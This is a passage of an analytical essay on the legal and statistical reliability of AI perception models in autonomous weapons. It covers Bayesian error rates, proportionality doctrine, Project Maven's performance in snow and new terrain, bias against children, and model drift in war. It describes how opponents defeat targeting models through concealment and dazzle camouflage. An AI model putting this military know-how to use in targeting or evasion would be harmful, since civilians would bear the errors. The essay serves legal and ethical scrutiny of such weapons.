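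If the miss rate drifts to 60% because people have started sheltering under tarpaulins, the model reports 600 of the 1,000 occupied scenes as clear. The chance that civilians are present after a "clear" report rises to 6.6%, and expected casualties rise to 0.33. Finally, suppose an opponent who wants the attacker to kill civilians can hide them from the model every time, and does so in places where civilians are present 80% of the time.

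| Circumstances | Scenes with civilians | Miss rate | Scenes reported "clear" | Civilians present after "clear" | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 10% | 8% | 86% | 0.9% | 0.05 |
| After drift | 10% | 60% | 92% | 6.6% | 0.33 |
| Opponent hides civilians | 80% | 100% | 99% | 81% | 4.0 |

The commander reads the same word in all three cases, although expected casualties are nearly ninety times as high in the last case as in the first. The crew would also see fewer warnings as the model got worse, which they could easily mistake for a good sign.

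The opponent has changed both the miss rate and the base rate. Expected casualties would be 0.5 if it had only hidden the civilians, leaving the base rate at 10%, and 1.3 if it had only chosen crowded places, leaving the miss rate at 8%. Once the model misses everyone, a "clear" report is almost worthless because it only moves the chance that civilians are present from 80% to 81%.

### When the model flags a military vehicle

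The other side of the comparison depends on whether the target is what the model labels it as. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on systems that flag suspects in large populations, uses Bayes' rule to work out what share of flags are true:

P(target | flag) = *sπ* ÷ (*sπ* + *q*(1 − *π*))

Here *π* is the base rate of targets, *s* is the share of targets the system flags, and *q* is the share of innocent people it flags. The same formula works for vehicles.

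Suppose that one vehicle in 100 on the roads around the market is military, and that the model flags 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it flags 90 of the 100 military ones and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so a flagged vehicle is military only 48% of the time. If conditions change and the model now flags 60% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, it flags 60 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so a flagged vehicle is military 11% of the time.

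How often a flag is right depends as much on the base rate, the share of vehicles that are military, as on the model. On a supply road near the front, where half the vehicles are military, the original model's flags would be right 99% of the time. A developer who tested it there could truthfully report excellent results, but a commander who then relied on its flags near the market would strike civilian vehicles slightly more often than military ones.

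A doubtful identification reduces the advantage that the attacker can reasonably anticipate. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, set out how. Michael Schmitt, the defender of preset casualty limits, wrote the article with Michael Schauss, a US Army lawyer. They multiply the value of the desired effect by the probability of achieving it, and they split that probability into three parts:

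probability of the effect = correct identification × destruction of the target × link between destruction and effect

The desired effect of striking the truck is to deprive a gun battery of shells. Suppose the warhead destroys what it hits 90% of the time, and destroying the truck has an 80% chance of depriving the battery of shells, because the battery may have other stocks. If the probability that the truck is correctly identified is 48%, the strike has a 34% chance of achieving the desired effect. If that probability is 11%, the chance falls to 8%.

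If the conditions that degraded the vehicle flags also raised the miss rate for people to 60%, expected harm would be seven times what it was in testing, and expected advantage would be less than a quarter of what it was. The screen would look the same, but the ratio of expected harm to expected advantage would be about 31 times as high as in testing.

### One model in a hundred weapons

These calculations treat each strike separately, but an army that buys a perception model may well install it in many weapons, all of which will then share its faults.

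Suppose a commander launches 100 munitions, each with a 1% chance of attacking civilians by mistake. On average there will be one mistaken attack, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, each arising from something like dirt on a single lens, the chance of ten or more mistaken attacks is about one in 13 million. If they all have the same cause, such as a new type of market awning that the model labels as an army truck, there is a 1% chance that all 100 munitions err and a 99% chance that none does, so the chance of ten or more mistaken attacks is one in a hundred.

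The errors need not coincide perfectly for this to happen. Suppose the model errs 60% of the time in the conditions met by one operation in a hundred, and 0.4% of the time in all the others. The average is still one mistaken attack per hundred munitions, and the chance of ten or more is still about 1%.

If each mistaken attack kills five people, the expected toll is five deaths in every version of the example, but only the versions with a shared cause carry a real risk of several hundred deaths. A proportionality judgement based only on the average, whether per strike or for the whole launch, will miss this difference. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, includes chains of unintended attacks after a malfunction among the hazards that regulators should assess, along with warhead size and mission length.

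Shared errors also change what a commander should do after the first mistake. If errors are independent, one mistaken attack doesn't change the chance that any of the other 99 munitions will err. In the example with the 60% error rate, one mistaken attack raises the chance that the model has met bad conditions from 1% to 60%, and the chance that the next munition errs from 1% to about 36%. The duty to suspend an attack would then probably require the commander to stop the remaining munitions, if someone learns of the mistake in time and can still contact them.

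For the same reason, agreement between weapons may be weak evidence that a target is military. Schmitt and Schauss observe that certainty increases when several intelligence sources point to the same target. If a second, independent detector as good as the first also flagged the vehicle, the chance that it is military would rise from 48% to 99%. A second munition running the same model on much the same view may add almost nothing. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, make the general point that sources are more valuable in Bayesian reasoning when they are both independent and diverse.

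### Which rule covers misidentification

If 52% of flagged vehicles are civilian, each carries two people, and a strike harms everyone inside, then a strike on a flagged vehicle kills or injures about one civilian occupant on average. That is more than twenty times the 0.05 casualties expected among bystanders the model missed. The expected harm in the proportionality comparison therefore depends heavily on whether these occupants should be counted.

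The wording of the proportionality rule does not cover harm to civilians misidentified as targets, because that harm is not incidental. A trader in a wrongly flagged truck, for example, is sitting in the object under attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, places misidentification under the treaty's rules on doubt and the duty to verify targets. He places uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike mainly under proportionality, because a commander who doesn't know whether the munition will hit a tank in a field or in a town cannot estimate the incidental harm.

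Trumbull imagines a munition that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He proposes flying it at night, when buses are probably empty, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools, where buses are probably parked. A commander can lower the risk this way without changing the error rate, because the munition encounters fewer buses and there are fewer children on them. A strike on an empty bus would still be a strike on a civilian object.

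Schmitt and Schauss also treat misidentification as a question of distinction, but they use a balancing test that resembles proportionality. The value of the desired effect, multiplied by its probability, must exceed the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept. Suppose the warhead is equally likely to destroy either kind of vehicle, and destroying the target is certain to produce the desired effect. If a flag is right 48% of the time, an attack passes the test only if the effect is worth more than 1.1 times the harm of hitting a civilian vehicle. At 11%, the effect must be worth more than 8.25 times that harm. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can measure these values. They decline to name a threshold, but they exclude attacks based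 on speculation.

Their framework therefore does not rule out attacking a vehicle that is more likely civilian than military if the expected military advantage is large enough. The legal scholar Adil Haque rejects such balancing. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), he argues that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before attacking, however much there is to gain. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply with the harm an error would cause, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, he says that attacking any target requires at least a reasonable belief based on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". A flag that is right 48% of the time does not meet this standard for any target.

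Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law, while theirs is an approach based on what states and the ICRC say about judging doubt in context. The sources do mostly treat doubt as a matter of context, but Haque's minimum is easier to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status, which would mean little if a valuable enough target could always override it. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a philosophical reply to Haque, also sets a minimum, but defines it as a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on soldiers' beliefs causes conceptual problems. That version suits an autonomous weapon better because the weapon has no beliefs.

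Before either test applies, the duty to take precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. In the Just Security article, Haque gives an example in which human analysts, not a model, made the mistake. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, killing four people. The coalition had 95 minutes of drone footage, spread over three days. It showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the analysts took as a sign that the Islamic State was controlling access.

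Haque objects that men open gates at family homes too. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether a building is military or civilian does not change the probability that it is military. More footage of the gate would have increased confidence without providing any new information about the building's use. Haque thinks verification requires looking for evidence inconsistent with civilian use, and he found nothing in the partly redacted report showing that further surveillance was infeasible.

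Software can introduce this kind of error at several points. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, which takes Israel's reported use of targeting software in Gaza as its example, distinguishes between defining a target in law, classifying a person or object under that definition, and identifying and locating that person or object. It argues that attackers must take precautions at all of these stages. If a model has wrongly classified a truck as a target, checking just before the strike that the munition is aimed at that truck will not correct the error.

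### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is still in doubt after verification "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It does not clearly cover a truck that might belong to an army or a trader, but Schmitt and Schauss regard it as self-evident that doubt can also bar attacks on objects outside that presumption.

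The treaty does not say how much doubt triggers the presumption, and its drafters left the point unsettled. States have since taken different views:

- The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty until there is proof to the contrary. Haque reads this as a high and fixed standard, and says that Spain has a similar one.
- France and the United Kingdom apply the presumption only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. They add that it does not override the commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation.
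- The United States for some years denied that customary law contained any such presumption. Its Defense Department's manual claimed that a presumption would require a degree of certainty that ignored "the realities of war", as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* records.

In *Misdirected* (2017), Haque called the American position unreasonable and dangerous. The Department of Defense changed it in 2023. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual also has a new section on verification. A Lawfare analysis of the change claims that no authority or scholar now thinks that even the slightest doubt bars an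 attack. That is hard to reconcile with Haque's reading of the Dutch manual, though even the strictest armies must tolerate some doubt in practice.

The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities makes the standard depend on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would cause to the attacker's forces or to protected people. Schmitt and Schauss describe Geoffrey Corn's proposal to borrow graduated standards from American search law. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to target military equipment in a conventional battle, while targeting civilians for taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of evidence.

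None of these sources sets a percentage. A flag that is right 48% of the time would fail the Dutch standard and probably leave substantial doubt under the British one. A flag that is right 11% of the time would be hard to defend under any of them unless other evidence supported it. The commander has to work out these probabilities before applying the standards, because the score beside the box on the screen does not give them.

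### Whether "expected" means probable

Lawyers disagree about whether harm to bystanders must be probable to count as "expected", and whether the attacker should discount unlikely harm.

The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare takes "expected" to mean probable, or more likely than not. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, thought that harm counts in full if it is reasonably expected and does not count if it is merely speculative. A minority thought that less likely harm requires less military advantage to justify it. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority. They multiply the value of each civilian or object by the probability of harm and add up the results. In their method, that probability depends partly on how reliable the attacker's information about the area is.

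The readings give different casualty counts for the "clear" reports. The Harvard reading gives zero at 0.9% and 6.6%, and five at 81%. The weighted reading gives 0.05, 0.33 and 4.0, respectively. The Tallinn majority's reading gives either zero or five, and it is unclear which applies at 6.6%.

The weighted reading works much better for repeated attacks. A hundred strikes after drift would cause about 33 casualties on average, yet each strike would count as zero expected casualties under the Harvard reading, so the total would also be zero. Schmitt and Schauss make a similar argument about single attacks: leaving out unlikely harm ignores a real risk to civilians, while counting it in full would rule out attacks that the law ought to permit. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal also argued that the weight of incidental harm depends on its likelihood, in the case against the Croatian general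 Ante Gotovina.

The drafting history gives some support to the opposing view. The treaty's negotiators chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", and the chosen wording seems to demand more certainty, although their rapporteur could not explain the difference. The weighted reading also has the same weakness as in the case of the hundred munitions, because it treats a 1% chance of 500 deaths as equal to five certain deaths.

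### From unknown error to unreasonable reliance

All these tests need a probability, and a commander who relies on a perception model has to derive it from the model's error rates. This leads to an argument against relying on such models in many of the conditions in which armed forces want to use them:

1. The attacker's estimates of harm and advantage must be reasonable.
2. Relying on a perception model for those estimates is reasonable only if the attacker knows its error rate in the circumstances well enough.
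3. Adversarial attacks, drift and new environments make that rate unknown.
4. In those conditions, therefore, relying on the model is unreasonable.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) explains why even a correct answer may not be enough to act on. A soldier might conclude that someone is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The charity also treats combatants, so if the conclusion is true, the soldier was right by luck. The same work considers a drone that normally combines its own visual classification with input from a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own classification, it may have to withdraw, even if that classification is correct.

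The first premise rests on the Galić test, which uses the standard of a reasonably well-informed person. The best objection is that the law requires only good faith. Under the American manual, commanders have long had to decide honestly on the information available, and a commander who sincerely trusts the display does that. But Trumbull, who also stresses good faith, adds that assessments must be reasonable and must account for information that combatants reasonably should have. If engineers have warned a commander that nobody knows the error rate in this town, the commander would also struggle to show good faith in treating "clear" as reliable.

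A harder objection to the second premise is that commanders have always relied on scouts, informants and tired analysts whose error rates nobody has measured. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which attributed the vast majority to human error, where people either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. If a model would make fewer of these mistakes, rejecting it because its error rate hasn't been measured could lead to more civilian deaths.

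This objection is a good reason not to demand a precise figure. "Well enough" should mean well enough to settle the decision. If a target is important enough to justify expected casualties of either 0.05 or 0.33, the commander need not know which figure is right, but does need grounds for ruling out 4.0. The commander still needs evidence about the model, because the claim that it makes fewer mistakes than an analyst is itself a claim about its error rate in those conditions. If the only comparison was made elsewhere or before the opponent adapted, it does not show which is safer now. Haque similarly requires evidence to be reliable as well as favourable. According to Schmitt and Schauss, he asks whether the evidence has enough weight to justify forming any belief at all.

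One objection to the third premise is that "unknown" is too strong. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Blanchard and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of that proposal, point out that predictability is a spectrum, with no obvious line between predictable and unpredictable weapons. They also argue that even a highly unpredictable system may be acceptable if it can do little harm. A commander may be able to set an upper limit on the harm while knowing almost nothing about the error rate.

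Bayes' rule supports this objection in some settings. Suppose civilians are present in only one scene in 1,000 on a stretch of open sea, again five at a time. Even if the model missed them every time, expected casualties after a "clear" report would be 0.005, a tenth of the figure on land when the model works as tested. The commander can ignore the miss rate at sea because civilians are so rare there. On the market road, where civilians are almost always nearby, a model that missed them every time would leave expected casualties close to the number of people at the stalls. Because the rarity of civilians doesn't limit the expected harm there, the commander would depend on the model to detect people whom an opponent could hide from it.

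## Why the same model performs differently in different environments

A commander has to rely on tests to estimate how often the model misses people on the market road, and every test uses images from particular places. A model that misses the people in 8% of occupied scenes in one town may miss them in half of those in another town on the same afternoon, with the same software.

Uneven performance means that a model's accuracy at a given time differs between places, sensors, weather conditions or groups of people. The cause is distribution shift, which means that the images from some of these settings differ from those the developers used to train and test the model. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time.

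### Cues that hold only in the training images

A model learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training images, so it may recognise army trucks partly by the muddy track beneath them. That cue also works on the images held back for testing, which usually come from the same flights. The test score is therefore high, and the flaw appears only when an army truck drives on asphalt or a trader parks a truck in mud.

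*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper by engineers at the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. In one hypothetical example, software helps a submarine crew classify ships, but its scores for one vessel are too close to settle whether it is military or civilian. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the score, shows that a harpoon raised the score for "military". The vessel is a fishing boat. Although the example is hypothetical, the error is plausible, and the crew discovers it only because someone looks at the heatmap.

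A model that relies on the right features can still fail when conditions hide them. Snow hides the outline of a vehicle and reduces its contrast with the ground. A view from directly overhead hides a truck's wheels and the profile of its cab. Recognition also depends on distance. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target recognition software in Ukraine now works at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in optimal conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier.

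Those ranges are for targets, and people are much smaller. If a camera shows a seven-metre truck as 70 pixels long, a person half a metre across is only five pixels wide. A munition may therefore be close enough to recognise the truck but too far away to count the shoppers.

A single average score can hide such weaknesses. Suppose a test set contains 950 images of tanks in clear weather and 50 in snow, and a model recognises 62% of the first group and 30% of the second. It recognises 604 tanks out of 1,000, so its developers can truthfully report an average of 60%. Even if it recognised no tanks in snow, the average would still be 59%. An army that knew only the average would not discover the weakness until it used the model in snow.

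### An Air Force model that was usually wrong

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, using data from another sensor. The program had performed well in ideal conditions, but on the new data it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

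The 90% in the headline was the model's confidence in its own outputs, not an accuracy the Air Force had measured. An officer who trusted the scores would have expected about 90 correct outputs in every 100 and received about 25. The loss of accuracy would have been less dangerous if the scores had fallen with it, because a confidence threshold would have removed many of the bad detections. With confidence still around 90%, a threshold of 0.8 would probably have let most of them through.

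Simpson gave no sample size and did not define accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. A 2026 Air Force Times article says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a change of input data, not use in the field.

Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should continue developing such programs. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator quoted in the Defense One article, explains why better data are hard to get. Models become brittle when too many of their training images come from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little from other angles, and they cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles. Some developers fill the gap with artificial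 images, which help only as far as they resemble what the sensor will record.

### Project Maven from Somalia to the Pacific

Project Maven has the fullest public record of uneven performance in a military system. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that all US combatant commands now use. Much of the record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026.

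The early figures mean little without a definition of "accuracy". Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. It later detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

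These figures may come from different trials, but a single trial could produce both. Suppose a video contains 100 people and vehicles, and the model detects 80 of them but also mistakes 90 bushes and shadows for people or vehicles. It has found 80% of the real ones, but 53% of its 170 detections are wrong.

The team trained its first models largely on drone footage from the Middle East. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said that once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, the team tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower.

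The same thing happened in Ukraine after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Manson said the algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so US staff could not use the algorithms to assess damage.

The most widely quoted comparison with people comes from Bloomberg figures relayed in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024). Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, which presumably makes tanks harder for people to identify too. Manson said the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it lacked a human baseline, so the 84% figure also deserves some caution.

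No published test appears to have replaced those figures. Air Force Times was still citing them in 2026, although it attributed results below 30% to bad weather or poor visibility in general. Newer accounts describe partial progress but don't give a comparable overall score. In Ukraine, the US team collected more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores, which had dropped to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover, but she did not say how far. Tanks in a column on an open road are much easier to find than tanks under trees, so success with the column would not guarantee success later in the war.

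Reports from Ukraine conflict on how well AI software detects concealed targets. CSIS says AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. The software may well work against some kinds of concealment and not others, and CSIS adds that the models need continuous new data as the opponent refines its methods.

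CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate at which drones successfully engage targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The gain comes from removing the need for constant manual control and a stable radio link, so the 70–80% figure does not measure how often the drones identify objects correctly.

In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss the attempt to move Maven's algorithms from satellite imagery to drones. Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones, partly because it was so difficult to fit the software to many different aircraft. In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels for a possible war over Taiwan. The resulting algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Accuracy is still "not where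 anyone would want it to be", Manson told The Wire China, and on a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

Civilian researchers have found similar gaps in how models perform on satellite imagery. WILDS, a set of benchmarks published in 2021, includes one that tests whether a model can classify how people use a building or piece of land. A standard model of the time, tested on images more recent than its training data, classified slightly more than half correctly worldwide but only about a third of those from Africa.

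Those scores are out of date, because developers have since trained much larger models on far more images, including vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The additional data should help in general, but it will close a regional gap only if it covers the neglected regions from the right viewpoint. Most photographs on the internet are taken from the ground, not from a drone.

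### Civilians whom the model undercounts

The published Maven figures concern tanks and other objects. They do not show how often the software misses civilians, or whether it misses some groups more than others. The same mechanism could make it do so. Children occupy fewer pixels than adults. A long robe changes the outline of a body, so a model trained where nobody wears one may fail to detect the wearer. Handcarts and three-wheeled taxis may be missing from the training labels, along with the people riding in them.

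Blanchard and Bruun (2024) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) treat such differences as bias. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, they suggest defining bias as "systemically skewed performance" that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours". The word "unjustifiably" is necessary because a targeting system should distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not one civilian from another by region or clothing.

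SIPRI's later study, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), covers both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Defense Magazine's *AI in Defense*, which summarises the study, says the errors that concern SIPRI include classifying civilians as combatants and overlooking protected people. The first error mainly threatens distinction, while the second distorts proportionality because the attacker leaves the overlooked people out of the expected harm.

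An officer cannot correct this undercount with the model's average detection rate. Suppose a model detects 90% of adults and 50% of children, and its developers test it on images showing 900 adults and 100 children. It detects 860 people, or 86%. Now suppose the munition's camera is pointed at a school gate at closing time, where 10 adults are collecting 40 children. The model detects about 29 people. An officer who knows the average divides 29 by 0.86 and estimates that 34 people are present, when there are 50. The correction fails because children make up 80% of the people at the gate but only 10% of those in the test images.

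The proportionality rule protects a child at the gate as much as an adult like those in the test set. If the attacker relies on the corrected count, the estimate of expected harm leaves out 16 people, most of them children. Their lives then carry less weight in the decision to attack, even though nobody intended that.

Equal error rates alone would not solve the problem. With 10 adults and 10 children present, a model that missed 40% of each group would be unbiased between them but would detect only 12 people. A biased model that missed 10% of the adults and 20% of the children would detect 17. The second model is clearly better for estimating harm, as long as the attacker knows both of its error rates and has some idea of who is present. Bias is a legal problem here mainly because it makes an estimate wrong in a way that the average error rate does not show.

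Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that bias tends to appear in subtler ways than policy debates suggest. They think it can affect compliance with distinction and proportionality, but especially with precautions. That emphasis makes sense, because precautions govern what an army does about a weakness it knows of or could find. If its engineers have found that the model misses children, the commander can look for a school on the map, ask for a second sensor or wait until the children have gone home. If nobody has checked, the army has failed to get information it could probably have had before the war.

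Human analysts have biases too. The analysts who watched the Razzo family's homes in Mosul treated an ordinary way of opening a gate as a sign of enemy activity. One advantage of a model is that testers can run it on thousands of labelled images and measure how often it misses each group. But they must first decide which groups to label. A test that records only "person" or "no person" will not show whether the model misses children more often than adults, however many images it includes.

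### Confining a model to conditions where it works

Armed forces can reply that no tool works everywhere and that they need only use a model where it performs well. The US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, as Anneken and colleagues summarise them, require systems to be reliable within a "defined domain of use". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey says that operators can check a model's work if its use is narrow enough for them to still have a good sense of what the results should look like.

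This is a sound answer for many uses. An analyst who asks a model to count aircraft at a known airfield will notice if it reports 400. The answer is weaker for an autonomous weapon, because no operator checks each detection after activation. Even when operators can check, the answer depends on them doing so. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

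To confine a model in this way, an army needs separate error rates for targets and for civilians in each set of conditions, not just the model's best score, because a model may find trucks reliably at a distance where it cannot find people. The army also has to know which conditions matter. Snow was an obvious risk for a model trained in the desert, but a tank without its turret was a less obvious one. The Defense Department's principles, in the same summary, include testing under "expected and unexpected conditions", but testers cannot list every unexpected condition in advance.

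The army must then be able to tell when the weapon has left the conditions in which it works. Simpson's example shows that the model's confidence may give no warning of this. Independent signs are more useful, such as a weather report, the angle of the camera, or a map of where the developers gathered their images. A munition could be programmed not to attack in snow or outside a surveyed district, provided that someone has identified those limits and its sensors can detect them. Such rules work less well for differences in population, because there is no equivalent of a weather report to show that a crowd contains more children than the test images did.

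Confining the system can also prevent the use for which an army bought it. Manson points out that algorithms matched to the terrain and to the enemy's weapons are essential in the opening days of a war, when an army most wants speed. In Ukraine, retraining took time, and Kraus says the US team was frequently passing along possible targets by May 2022, some three months after the invasion. An army that obeyed its own limits would have to do without the model until it had been retrained and retested, or use it only for tasks in which a mistake could not lead to an attack.

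In her conversation with Bateman, Manson describes how US planners might accept weaker algorithms in a war at sea. She reports an argument that the military could declare a section of water hostile after giving commercial ships and small civilian boats time to leave. An algorithm that could detect a vessel but not identify it might then be good enough, though nobody would accept the same performance in a city.

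The argument relies on there being no civilians in the area, so it does not require the model to be accurate about them, and the base rate of civilians matters more than the model's miss rate. But a fishing boat with a broken engine, or one whose crew never heard the warning, would still be there when the weapon arrived. An algorithm that cannot tell one vessel from another would not protect the boat's crew, so the attacker would need some other way to check that the water was empty.

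## How a model approved as reliable becomes unreliable over time

An army can restrict a model to the conditions in which it works, but those conditions may change. Suppose it tests a munition's perception model above a town's market road in June and approves it. By November, the opposing army has repainted its trucks and begun moving soldiers in grain lorries, and families who had fled the town have returned. The software has not changed, but the commander can no longer assume that the error rates measured in June apply.

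A model approved as reliable can become unreliable through drift, which is distribution shift that develops after approval. The inputs, the frequency of each class, or the meaning of a given input can change, and an army has to detect and correct each kind of change differently.

### What changes when a model drifts

A model's inputs change when the same objects start to look different on camera. Russian crews have painted vivid stripes on vehicles to confuse Ukrainian models, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explains that a striped vehicle no longer looks like the classifier's training images. Snow or a newly issued type of truck can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Because a striped army truck still belongs to the same category, engineers can train a model to recognise it if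 they have enough new images.

When the frequencies change, objects look the same but some become more or less common. Suppose most civilians had fled the town by June, so that they appeared in only 1% of the scenes around suspected targets. With the 8% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate of the earlier example, about one "clear" report in 1,200 is wrong. By November people have returned and appear in 40% of scenes. The model still misses them in 8% of those scenes, but now about one "clear" report in 19 is wrong. With five people in each occupied scene, expected casualties per strike rise from 0.004 to 0.27. Engineers who retested the model would find no fault, because its error rates are the same as in June, but the assumption about how often civilians are present is out of date.

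When the meaning of an image changes, the label that used to be correct becomes wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 grain lorries of one make in the district, all of them civilian in June. By November the opposing army has taken 200 and is using them to carry troops, which makes those 200 military objectives for as long as it does so. Even if the image is sharp and the model identifies the make and year correctly, nothing in the picture distinguishes the 200 from the other 800. A model using only the picture could at best assign each lorry a 20% chance of being military.

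Better vision would not help, because a grain lorry still matches the stored example after it changes hands. If engineers keep the old label, the munition will not flag 200 troop carriers. If they relabel that make as a troop carrier, four in five of the lorries it flags will be civilian. Someone has to supply a fact from outside the picture, such as who climbed into the back or which depot the lorry left. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the AI in modern drones as comparing camera images with previously uploaded examples, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

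The estimate of incidental harm can also become wrong when a building's use changes but its appearance doesn't. If displaced families move into a warehouse that once held cement, the model still correctly labels it a warehouse because the roof looks the same. An attacker who relies on that label leaves the families out of the expected harm.

### Why war speeds drift and hides it

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published an early account of these problems in military systems. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argued that an autonomous system needs complete, relevant and accurate data that match the data its developers used to build and test it. War makes such data hard to collect, and a battlefield always varies more than a test set does. Some failures will therefore be inevitable but impossible to anticipate, and he calls these "known unknowns".

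Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about the report, describes a video demonstration from October 2020. In it, an executive of a military sensor company boasted that its algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software also marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

The things a model has to recognise usually change slowly in peacetime, but in war the opponent repaints its vehicles, the front moves, civilians flee and return, and armies short of transport take whatever they can find. A model can become less useful even if nobody tries to deceive it, as happened in Ukraine. In 2022, volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team trained models on footage from fixed roadside cameras to track Russian vehicles. CSIS reports that those models became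 less useful when Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. The team switched to drone footage, which showed objects from different viewpoints and at different resolutions and sizes.

Peacetime users of such models also tend to find out when the models go wrong. A bank that uses a model to spot fraud learns within weeks which payments its customers have disputed, and can compare those with the model's output. Engineers call such correct answers ground truth. An army gets ground truth late or never. After a strike on the truck, there is only wreckage to examine, and the opponent may control the street. If the model missed a family behind the stalls, they will not appear in the log, which lists only what the model detected.

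Counts of the dead are an unreliable way to tell whether a model has drifted. Video from above shows a collapsed roof but not the people under it, so an attacker who relies on it will tend to undercount deaths. Suppose an army confirms one civilian death in five, and the true toll is 10 a month. Drift then raises the toll to 30, while heavier fighting makes investigation harder, so the army confirms only one death in fifteen. Its records would show two deaths a month both before and after the drift, even though the true toll had tripled.

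Inaccurate records can also make the next model less reliable. If a crew hits a farmer's lorry and logs it as a destroyed troop carrier, engineers may later train the model on that entry as a correct example.

The model's confidence also does not reliably reveal drift. It may fall when the inputs change, although it stayed high in the US Air Force's experimental program. If the only change is in how often things appear or what they mean, there is no reason for confidence to fall, because each image still resembles those in the training set.

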